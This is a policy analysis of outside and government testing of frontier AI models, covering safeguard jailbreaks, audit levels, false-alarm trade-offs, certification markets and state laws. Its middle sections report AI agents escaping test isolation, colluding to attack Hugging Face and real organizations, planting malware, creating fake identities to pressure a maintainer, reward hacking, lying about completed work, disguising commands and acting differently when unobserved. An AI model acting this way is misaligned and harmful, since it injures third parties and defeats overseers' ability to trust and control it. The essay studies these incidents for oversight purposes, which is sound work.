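OpenAI released the model anyway and disclosed the problem in its system card. Other outside testers had separately tested the safeguards against hacking, and the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak they had found and verified. That is some reassurance, but it doesn't establish that the final safeguards would have stopped AISI's attack, let alone a new variation on it.

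A repair can stop one attack but miss a similar one, and a later change can bring an old weakness back. To guard against old weaknesses returning in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, along with new automated attacks. A developer can run such checks itself, but outside testers can contribute attacks that its staff haven't thought of, and these may work even on a model that resists every older attack. In February 2026, for instance, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

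### Would the developers have found the faults anyway?

In these cases, outside testers found faults and developers fixed at least some of them. But the testing improved the systems only if the developers probably would not have found the same faults in time themselves.

The ChatGPT Agent case is fairly strong evidence for this. The flaws were in a released product, so OpenAI's own testing had either missed them or not led to fixes before launch. OpenAI might have found them itself a month later, but users would have been exposed until then. The biological safeguards provide some evidence too. OpenAI describes more than 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns, and AISI still reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. But some of these were in prototypes, where a company expects to find faults. Anthropic's account has the same problem because it doesn't separate the weaknesses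 that testers found in early versions from those that had survived its own final checks.

A direct comparison would be more convincing. The developer's team and an outside team could examine the same version of a model for the same number of hours, each submitting its findings before seeing the other's. The faults that only the outside team found would be a reasonable estimate of what it added. Neither of the September 2025 accounts includes such a comparison. OpenAI says only that external experts help it spot issues it "might otherwise miss".

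Even if outside testers are necessary, they don't have to work for a government. Anthropic also pays members of the public who report weaknesses. It says this produces many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex and subtle attacks. Governments probably have the greatest advantage where secret knowledge matters. Their advantage is much less obvious for an ordinary software flaw, which a good private security firm might have found.

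### Evidence from outside the companies

The government bodies have said little about their own successes. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements but referred readers to the developers' posts for details. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did much the same. These statements confirm that the work took place but don't independently measure how much it helped.

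Developers choose whether to publish such accounts, and a company that had ignored a serious finding would have little reason to write one. AISI says it mostly shared its results privately with government and AI companies before its first Trends Report. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what proportion of reported faults the developers fixed.

The Trends Report, published in December 2025, is better evidence because AISI did the measuring. AISI defeated every system whose safeguards it tested, but the work took much longer on the later of two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. They could defeat the earlier system using a publicly known weakness but needed a new attack for the later one.

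This is a large improvement, though 7 hours is only one working day for an expert. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing. AISI does not name the two systems, and it credits additional layers of safeguards, including better safety training and real-time monitoring, as well as greater effort to find and fix jailbreaks. Progress was much weaker outside biological misuse, and basic attacks still worked on some recent systems.

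The report does rule out one rival explanation, that safeguards improve automatically as models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into them. Outside testing may prompt some of that effort, but developers can also decide to make it on their own.

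In July 2026, the AI safety research organization FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but that an attacker could get past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

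This is only weak evidence for government testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with CAISI for much longer than Google and xAI had, but Google DeepMind already had a partnership with AISI, which AISI described as "deepening" in December 2025. Four models are also far too few to separate the effects of testing from those of company policy. A developer that takes misuse seriously is likely both to welcome testers and to spend more on defenses, so its safeguards might be stronger even if the testers never found anything.

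### Safer models and better products

The repair to ChatGPT Agent protected users from attackers and presumably had no downside for users. A stricter misuse filter, however, restricts what users can do and will block some harmless requests.

Since nearly all requests are harmless, even a small rise in the false positive rate can affect many people. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. After a repair, its filter catches 95 of the malicious requests instead of 80, but blocks 0.2% of the harmless ones instead of 0.1%. Each day it stops 15 more malicious requests and blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the 15 requests could help someone make a biological weapon, but if they concern petty fraud, the repair has probably made the product worse.

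Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported false positive rates in September 2025, so their accounts support the claim that safeguards became harder to defeat, but not the broader claim that the products became better. AISI suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against in subjects with fewer harmless uses. Hacking is a difficult case because security staff and criminals often look for the same weaknesses.

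Outsiders can also help developers avoid blocking legitimate work. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI consulted a group of advisers, the Cyber Frontier Risk Council, about where its safeguards might block legitimate defensive work. The council recommended keeping many kinds of authorized research available, such as work on software that the user owns, and restricting some advanced help to verified defenders. OpenAI says this feedback informed the design of the safeguards. It also admits that its system for restricting or banning accounts is a "coarse tool" that may flag some valuable defensive work. A testing program that rewards only successful attacks would push developers toward stricter filters, so it makes sense for testers to also count the harmless requests that safeguards block.

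Some outside testers look for faults that matter to almost every customer. Apollo Research, a private organization that studies deception by AI systems, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about having completed it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Fixing this would help programmers whether or not it reduced misuse. Apollo had tested a version representative of the final model, and OpenAI published the result in the system card at launch. By publishing it, OpenAI warned customers to check the model's work but didn't make that work more reliable.

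### What deeper access would add

Testers who examine only a model can't tell whether the developer acts on their reports, or how it uses models that it hasn't released. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving private auditors deep access to confidential information so that they can check developers' safety and security claims. Auditors might examine the model's internals and training, check how the company allocates its computing power, read its records of safety decisions and interview staff.

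Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole company. The paper wants the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.
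- **AAL-3** would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine more of its systems and procedures.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The paper considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organizationally out of reach for now.

An auditor with AAL-2 access might have compared GPT-5.5's final safeguards with the version AISI defeated, and asked why OpenAI launched the model before AISI could verify the repair. Such an auditor could also examine models that a company uses only internally. Tests before public release may come too late for these models. Government testers have begun some work of this kind. In July 2026, AISI described early lessons from attacking the systems that frontier companies use to monitor AI internally.

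Developers continually change their models and the software around them, so the paper warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, even when testers have deeper access. It recommends that testers state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. After an initial test before launch, automated monitoring would track fast-moving parts of the system, and a major release or serious incident would trigger a new review.

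Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine, which is difficult if those companies pay them. The paper recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Government testers aren't paid by developers, but they can come under political pressure, and the paper argues that auditors should be free of that too.

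All of this would take staff time, and each extra person with access to a company's secrets might leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the most sensitive material to a few auditors, who would read it on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that might gain from more demand for outside scrutiny, such as METR and Apollo Research. But developers' experience supports part of the paper's case. Anthropic reports that deeper access let government testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities, and it had little to gain commercially from saying so.

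## When tests mislead or cause harm

Microsoft claimed a benefit only for "well-constructed" tests. A poor test can clear a dangerous model or delay a safe one, and testing can itself cause harm. In 2026, several models attacked real organizations during cybersecurity tests.

### What makes a test well constructed

A test score matters only if testers can learn something about real harm from it. A model might get full marks on a multiple-choice virology exam and still be no use to somebody trying to grow a virus. Testers can judge the danger better by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already have. Suppose 30% of novices complete a harmless imitation of a dangerous laboratory procedure with a new model's help. If only 5% manage it with a search engine and older models, the new model adds a lot of risk, but if 27% do, holding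 it back would protect almost nobody.

Officials are still working out how to measure uplift. In November 2026, two years after making its first agreements with developers, CAISI asked for public comments on a draft document about it, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

Testers also need to work hard to draw out a model's abilities. AISI's two weeks of experiments on one model showed that a quick test can miss much of what a model can do. A low score may mean only that the testers stopped too early, so it deserves less trust than a high score, provided the high score is legitimate.

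Other teams should be able to repeat a test result, but this is difficult because a model can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. GPT-5.5 succeeded at AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a second team making ten attempts would have about a 35% chance of seeing no successes (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Testers should report how many attempts they made and what tools and computing budget they gave the model.

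### Passing a dangerous model and stopping a safe one

Testers who sort models into dangerous and safe can miss a dangerous model or wrongly flag a safe one. Suppose developers submit 400 models, of which 20 (5%) are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It catches 16 dangerous models, misses 4, and holds up 38 safe ones, or about 2.4 for each dangerous model caught.

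Officials who wanted to miss fewer dangerous models could lower the score at which they stop a release. Suppose this raised the share of dangerous models they caught to 95%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 30%:

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Dangerous models missed | 4 | 1 |
| Safe models held up, out of 380 | 38 | 114 |
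| Safe models held up per dangerous one caught | 2.4 | 6 |

The stricter threshold catches three more dangerous models but also delays 76 more safe ones, about 25 for each extra catch. That trade-off may be worthwhile if a miss could lead to mass casualties and a delay lasts two weeks, but it would be terrible if a delay lasted a year and the danger was slightly better phishing emails. A false alarm does much less harm under a voluntary agreement, because the developer can release the model anyway.

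The results also depend heavily on how rare dangerous models are. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and *f* the false alarm rate, the test holds up (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pc*) safe models for each dangerous one it catches. With the original threshold and only 1% of models dangerous, this figure rises from 2.4 to about 12. This is a reason to test only the most capable models, which are presumably more likely to be dangerous.

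Retesting the models that failed would help if the second team's mistakes were independent of the first team's. At the original error rates, the second team would clear about 34 of the 38 safe models, but also about 3 of the 16 dangerous ones. If both teams used the same flawed benchmark, the second would mostly repeat the first's mistakes.

Nobody knows how often tests of frontier models give the wrong result. If officials allow a dangerous model, the danger may become clear after release, but if they hold back a safe one, nobody sees how it would have behaved in use. Even when a finding is disputed, as with the one behind the government's June 2026 order against Anthropic, it can be hard to establish whether it was a false alarm.

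### Tests that reached real systems

The largest incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to the agents' effort to learn how the scoring worked. Many of them had started looking for ways to cheat after getting tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible.

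OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. A law that required testing only before public release would not have covered that model.

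Anthropic found similar cases in its own records. It disclosed three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it identified a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January. In each case, a Claude model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

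Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures. But in its September assessment, it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

These incidents are a better argument for rules about how companies contain and monitor models internally than against government testing, because the developers were testing their own models. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new regulation but still supports concrete security requirements for training and a duty to report serious incidents with internal models. Hiring an outside specialist isn't enough, since the same outside partner had built all four tests that went wrong at Anthropic.

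AISI's incident is more awkward for supporters of government testing. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, so the counts don't give a reliable rate of such behavior for either model.

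In this case, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do. Its general security monitoring caught the activity up to three days after it began, and staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

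Government testers are useful largely because they test models without safeguards, so AISI can't simply stop doing it. But a law that sent a version of every frontier model without safeguards to a government tester would create another place where such an accident could happen, so the tester would need containment at least as good as a developer's. AISI is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that its tasks are solvable. Some of these controls may make the tests less realistic, because real attackers can download whatever tools they like.

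The investigations have limits too. METR sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. It acknowledges that some of its drafting was influenced by concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI redacted nothing important to them beyond what the report notes. That is somewhat reassuring, but an investigator who needs the company's permission to return is less independent than one with a legal right of access.

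### When models cheat or recognize a test

A model can get a high score by cheating. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes reward hacking, in which AI systems in its tests exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. METR concluded that the systems were aware that users didn't want this and did it anyway. Testers who don't notice the cheating will overestimate a model's skill at the task. They may also underestimate its danger, as with the ExploitGym agents, whose most alarming ability, organizing an attack, was not one the test was designed to measure.

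Broken tasks can reward cheating. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* cites an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted answers the agents had worked out by cheating, so an honest agent that gave up could have scored worse than one that cheated.

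Even the record of a test may be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. METR also had far too much material for three people to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as "often-unreliable".

Testing a model's behavior is even harder when the model might recognize the test. A common worry is that it will behave well because it is being observed. Anthropic found one sign of this in Mythos 5, which was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. But in the hacking incidents, recognizing a test, or claiming to, seems to have made some models behave worse. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems.

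This makes Anthropic's later results difficult to interpret. When the company recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, in which case 30% overestimates how often they would cause harm there. But Mythos 5's statements did not reliably predict its actions. When Anthropic reran parts of the original incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

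Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed behavior this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. It has since added one, but expects other gaps to remain.

Microsoft's qualifier is thus easier to satisfy for some tests than for others. A model that completes a difficult hacking task without cheating has the ability to do it, but good behavior in a test shows only how a model behaves in that setting.

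### Whether CAISI can keep up

Testers need time and experience to design good tests, and CAISI has had trouble keeping its leaders. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as director after four days. Chris Fall took over in April 2026 and resigned three months later, leaving the head of NIST as acting director (MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). An official told reporters that Fall's appointment had always been interim, according to ExecutiveGov.

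In October, the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to a story in The Information summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the president's science policy and cybersecurity chiefs. The move might make it easier to get help from other agencies, but it would take senior people out of a tiny division and bring testing closer to politics.

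The administration also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out the June executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause didn't cover testing, but it can still make the tests worse because outsiders can't repeat or criticize work they can't read. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter urging the White House to let CAISI publish, partly because its research helps companies that build models and benchmarks. The November draft on uplift shows that CAISI can publish at least some work on methods.

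More money would solve only part of the problem. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI's responsibilities are not set out in law, so even with a budget as large as AISI's, it might lack the authority to do its job.

A law could give CAISI that authority and still leave it with too few testers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan argues that such a test constrains developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, and therefore least when CAISI is busiest.

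Suppose CAISI has two teams, each of which needs three weeks to test a model, and five developers submit models on the same day. With a 30-day deadline, CAISI finishes two tests, and the other three models can be released without a completed test. If developers had to wait for their results, the last would wait nine weeks, even if nobody found anything wrong with its model. A shortage of testers can let dangerous models through or hold up safe ones, just as a bad test can. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline. A three-week extension would let it finish four of the five tests.

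OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this objection by delaying compulsory testing until CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. Developers would also have to publish CAISI's findings and their response, and could still be liable for severe harm. Khan considers this workable for most of the framework and sees value in not having a single government censor. But disclosure wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe, and liability wouldn't undo the damage.

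Hiring may be the hardest part. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, and Khan expects expert staff and classified computing facilities to be scarcer than raw computing power. Special hiring rules could speed up recruitment but wouldn't close the pay gap with industry. Lorica also doubts that agencies can hire enough experts and favors private testers, as long as they don't depend on the companies they assess. Credit rating agencies did before the financial crisis. In response to the general case for private assessors, Khan says there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could test their models itself, perhaps sooner than it could build and certify a private industry. Government and private testers would both have to come from much the same small pool of experts.

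More staff would not immediately supply the missing methods either. Khan notes that recursive self-improvement and loss of control have no agreed measures, and that OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop methods with the companies it tests. The proposal would also override state laws covering the same risks. If Congress overrode those laws before CAISI had working tests, developers could spend years under a federal testing duty that nobody could carry out.

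## Customer trust and predictable rules

In arguing for testing, Microsoft assumed that customers would trust models more if outsiders had checked them. If buyers act on that trust, a developer could gain sales even from a test that finds nothing wrong. Clear rules might also help developers plan. Both effects concern product sales more than model quality.

### Why buyers might pay for an independent check

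The economist George Akerlof called the underlying problem a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car. The seller knows whether a car is sound, but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, the average quality drops, and the price falls again.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, who promote certification, apply this argument to AI in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). They argue that a company that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing can't charge more for its product, because buyers can't distinguish the company from a rival that merely makes the same claims.

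Suppose a hospital would pay $100 a month per user for a safe model and $40 for an unsafe one. The safe model costs $80 to provide and the unsafe one $30. If half the models on sale are safe and the hospital can't tell which, it might offer $70 for any of them. Sellers of safe models would then lose $10 per user and leave the market. With a perfectly reliable certificate, they could charge $100, so certification would be worthwhile if it cost less than $20 a month per user.

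The benefit shrinks quickly if unsafe models can also get certified. If a third of them did, only 75% of certified models would be safe. The hospital would offer $85, which leaves $5 to pay for certification. If half did, the hospital would offer $80, and the certificate would be worth nothing to an honest seller.

Developers could publish their own test results instead, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its weaknesses gives useful information to competitors and to people who might sue it, while a rival that says little avoids both problems. Buyers also have no way to verify what the company publishes.

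The frontier AI market differs a lot from the used car market because it has only a few developers, most of them famous, and buyers can try a model before committing to it. A law firm can easily find out how well a model summarizes contracts, but it will find it much harder to learn how the model behaves under attack or in a rare emergency, so an independent check is more useful in those cases.

Buyers may also worry about different dangers than the government does. A hospital has a strong reason to avoid a model that invents drug doses, but little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a power grid, because most of the damage from such an attack would fall on other people. Customer demand therefore provides only weak support for the national security tests that CAISI and AISI specialize in.

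A certificate for a model may not cover what the buyer wants to know. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to a particular version and use of a model. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and they think only the screening may need an independent evaluation.

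### What people say and what they buy

In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans favored mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development. Yet many people evidently use AI without the stricter rules they want. The same paper cites a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organizations already used AI in at least one business function.

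Investors have a similar gap between opinion and action. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good, so most would struggle to act on that belief.

Experiments are more informative because researchers can vary what people know and watch what they choose. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with 330 participants. Each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and earned a small bonus for each correct one. They could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones, or "lemons," 15%.

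Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which was only partly reliable because a third of the lemons also had a high score. The label made no clear difference to how often people used AI, but it helped them avoid the lemons. With three lemons in the pool, people who saw the label got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten. With six lemons they got about 0.8 more right, and with nine there was no clear improvement.

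Participants used AI more when they had full information about the systems, although the researchers tested this only with nine low-quality systems ("lemons") in the pool. Participants still delegated just 58% of their decisions to AI, even though they could have identified the one good system every time.

The experiment suggests that a partly reliable check might move customers from bad products to good ones without enlarging the market. That would help developers with good models and hurt those with bad ones. But the experiment measured accuracy rather than safety, and prices were fixed, so good sellers couldn't charge more.

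Other evidence suggests that buyers may ignore a certificate. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated financial adviser. Some read that a reliable agency had certified the adviser, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would consider their preferences. Neither assurance had much effect on people's trust or on how much they invested. The paper also cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used such advisers called certification very important, so people seem much more ready to say that certification matters than to invest more because of it.

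News that the investment had succeeded or failed changed trust much more. If AI customers react the same way, testing may help sales mainly by preventing embarrassing failures, and the certificate itself may add little.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites two other studies of labels, one that found AI trust labels increased users' trust and another that found no evidence of this. Tausch and colleagues mention the possible explanation that labels help only when people don't already trust a product much. If so, a certificate would help an unknown start-up more than it would help Microsoft.

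Regulation might even put some buyers off. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) randomly showed more than a thousand US managers information about different proposed AI regulations. The managers became more concerned about safety, privacy and bias, but they intended to adopt less AI. The researchers measured intent by asking in how many business processes, up to ten, the managers would adopt AI the following year, and the average was about 3.4, according to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*

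This evidence is about intentions and may not apply to testing. A manager who reads about a new regulation may expect paperwork and lawsuits for their own company, but a government test of a developer's model would impose no duties on the buyer. Still, the evidence is a reason not to assume that regulation reassures businesses.

*State level AI laws may drive adoption of AI tools*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It found correlations of 0.42 to 0.46 between the presence of AI laws in a state and searches for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But searches don't measure purchases, and states like California have large technology industries that could explain both the laws and the searches. The group lists more active tech sectors among the possible reasons for the correlation.

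Certification could affect sales through purchasing rules and insurance, even if it doesn't increase customers' trust. A bank whose rules require a certificate would have to buy from a certified developer whether or not its employees found certificates reassuring. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball predicts that once a certification system existed, few large corporations would use models from uncertified developers, and those developers would struggle to get insurance. Governments could also refuse to buy from them.

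The mechanism is plausible, but Ball cites no contracts or insurance premiums as evidence. He was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay, and he is affiliated with Fathom, which works on proposals for private auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also argues that the details of an assessment shape purchasing decisions, but Desai's company sells assessments. Records of what buyers paid, or what insurers charged, before and after a developer had its models checked would be better evidence.

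### Planning without clear rules

Smith argued for predictable rules in July 2026, after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to limit a release. In an interview with Nolan (2026), *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, he said that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He didn't object to the government acting against Anthropic's model, because he thought officials had a real security concern. But he wanted them to have a better tool than export controls, and to regulate effectively without being "heavy-handed".

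The two developers had gone through different processes within weeks of each other, as Nolan notes, and officials had published no standard for either. They also hadn't disclosed how they chose the "trusted partners" who could use a restricted model.

Customers have to plan too. Smith said foreign buyers would want "certainty of supply" before buying American AI services. After the action against Anthropic, a British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost access to crucial technology overnight. A hospital might reasonably choose a slightly worse model if it was confident of still having access next month.

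Ball compares AI with the crypto industry, where companies faced what he calls the "raw exercise of state power" under President Biden. According to Ball, even most of the industry's hardcore libertarians came to think clear and predictable regulation was far preferable to this. He sees few useful parallels between the two industries, but he thinks the same change of mind is happening in AI.

The comparison supports a fairly narrow claim, because an industry may prefer clear rules to unpredictable enforcement and still prefer no rules to either. Companies that ask for clear rules may also expect those rules to be mild.

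An unclear rule can cost a developer more than a strict one. Suppose a strict rule delays every release by eight weeks, and each week of delay costs the developer $5 million in sales. The developer loses $40 million on each release, but it knows the release date and can reserve the computers it needs to serve customers from week eight.

Now suppose that officials either approve a model at once or hold it for twelve weeks, with equal probability, and the developer can't predict which. The average delay is six weeks. If the developer reserves computers from the start and idle ones cost $10 million a week, a hold costs it $120 million for the computers and $60 million in lost sales, so its expected loss is $90 million. If it reserves them from week twelve instead, it loses only the $60 million in sales, but it does so every time. The second plan is better on average, so the developer waits until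 week twelve and gains nothing when officials approve the model quickly.

The result holds only if the idle computers are wasted. If the developer could use them for research at no loss, the unclear rule would cost $30 million on average, less than the strict one. Developers have other uses for computers, so uncertainty probably does more harm to commitments they can't easily redirect, such as a contract that promises a customer a particular date.

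Unclear rules also make it hard for developers to prepare. A developer that knows the required test can run it during training and fix problems early. Ball complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements, so developers couldn't prepare in a way that would reliably satisfy officials.

Precise rules also have drawbacks. Ball thinks a safety standard written in June could be irrelevant by September, and developers can aim for the minimum a precise rule requires. Lawmakers could avoid some of this trade-off by fixing procedural requirements, such as deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal, while letting officials update the tests.

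### One federal standard or many state ones

Developers often ask for one national rule in place of differing state laws. In June 2026, six months after President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The differences are especially clear in the laws and bills on private auditors, which Kalkar and colleagues compare:

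| Law or bill | Status in October 2026 | Main provisions on auditors |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Auditors can apply for official designation, but developers don't have to hire one |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | The state can approve up to five auditors in a pilot program, and companies that pass get some help with evidence in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers need an annual audit from 2028 |
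| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | CAISI would license auditors to examine frontier models twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | The Commerce Department would license auditors to assess very large frontier developers twice a year |

California designates auditors but does not require developers to hire them, while Illinois requires audits without saying who should approve the auditors. A federal law could require audits by designated auditors, and a developer would then need only one audit to satisfy every state.

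The main objection is that Congress might replace working state laws with something weaker. The Great American AI Act, drafted by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. The time limit makes a mistake easier to correct, but also means developers couldn't count on the federal rule for long.

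The gain in predictability might be modest for frontier developers, because the main state laws on frontier models are already similar. Differences between state laws probably matter more to companies that sell AI products in many regulated industries.

The fight over whether the federal government can override state AI laws also creates uncertainty. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase these laws, and it has contested every federal attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If EPIC is right, an executive order can't give developers one standard. Congress could, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Londono sees this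 as a good opportunity for a light federal law, but it could equally lead to a long stalemate in which developers have to prepare for both outcomes.

### Private auditors with a government license

Ball wants the government to license private auditors to examine AI developers, much as it licenses accountants. He argues that private bodies could pay experts more than the civil service does, buy computing power faster and try new methods, such as continuous audits done partly by AI. Different auditors could specialize in hacking, biological risks or the use of AI to build better AI. A developer would know which certificate it needed and who could grant it.

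Auditors might only check whether a developer keeps its own promises. A company with a demanding safety framework could then fail its audit, while one that promised very little could pass easily.

Ball accepts that this criticism is legitimate, but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the leading developers are best placed to write good ones, and that auditors who work inside several companies would gradually learn what works. This is a reasonable defense of starting with the companies' own frameworks. But until the auditors have a common standard, the certificate shows only that a company follows its own framework. A customer who took it as proof that the model was safe would be in the same position as the hospital that relies on a certificate many unsafe models can get.

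Payment is another weakness, since an auditor that wants repeat business from a developer has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund and that a separate administrator choose the auditor for each job. This would remove much of the incentive to please the developer, though the administrator would need to know enough about AI to choose suitable auditors.

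The White House accord has no common standard or separate funding. Desai objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could fulfill the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Customers have little reason to regard competitors as neutral, though competitors may be keen to find one another's faults.

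### Protection from lawsuits

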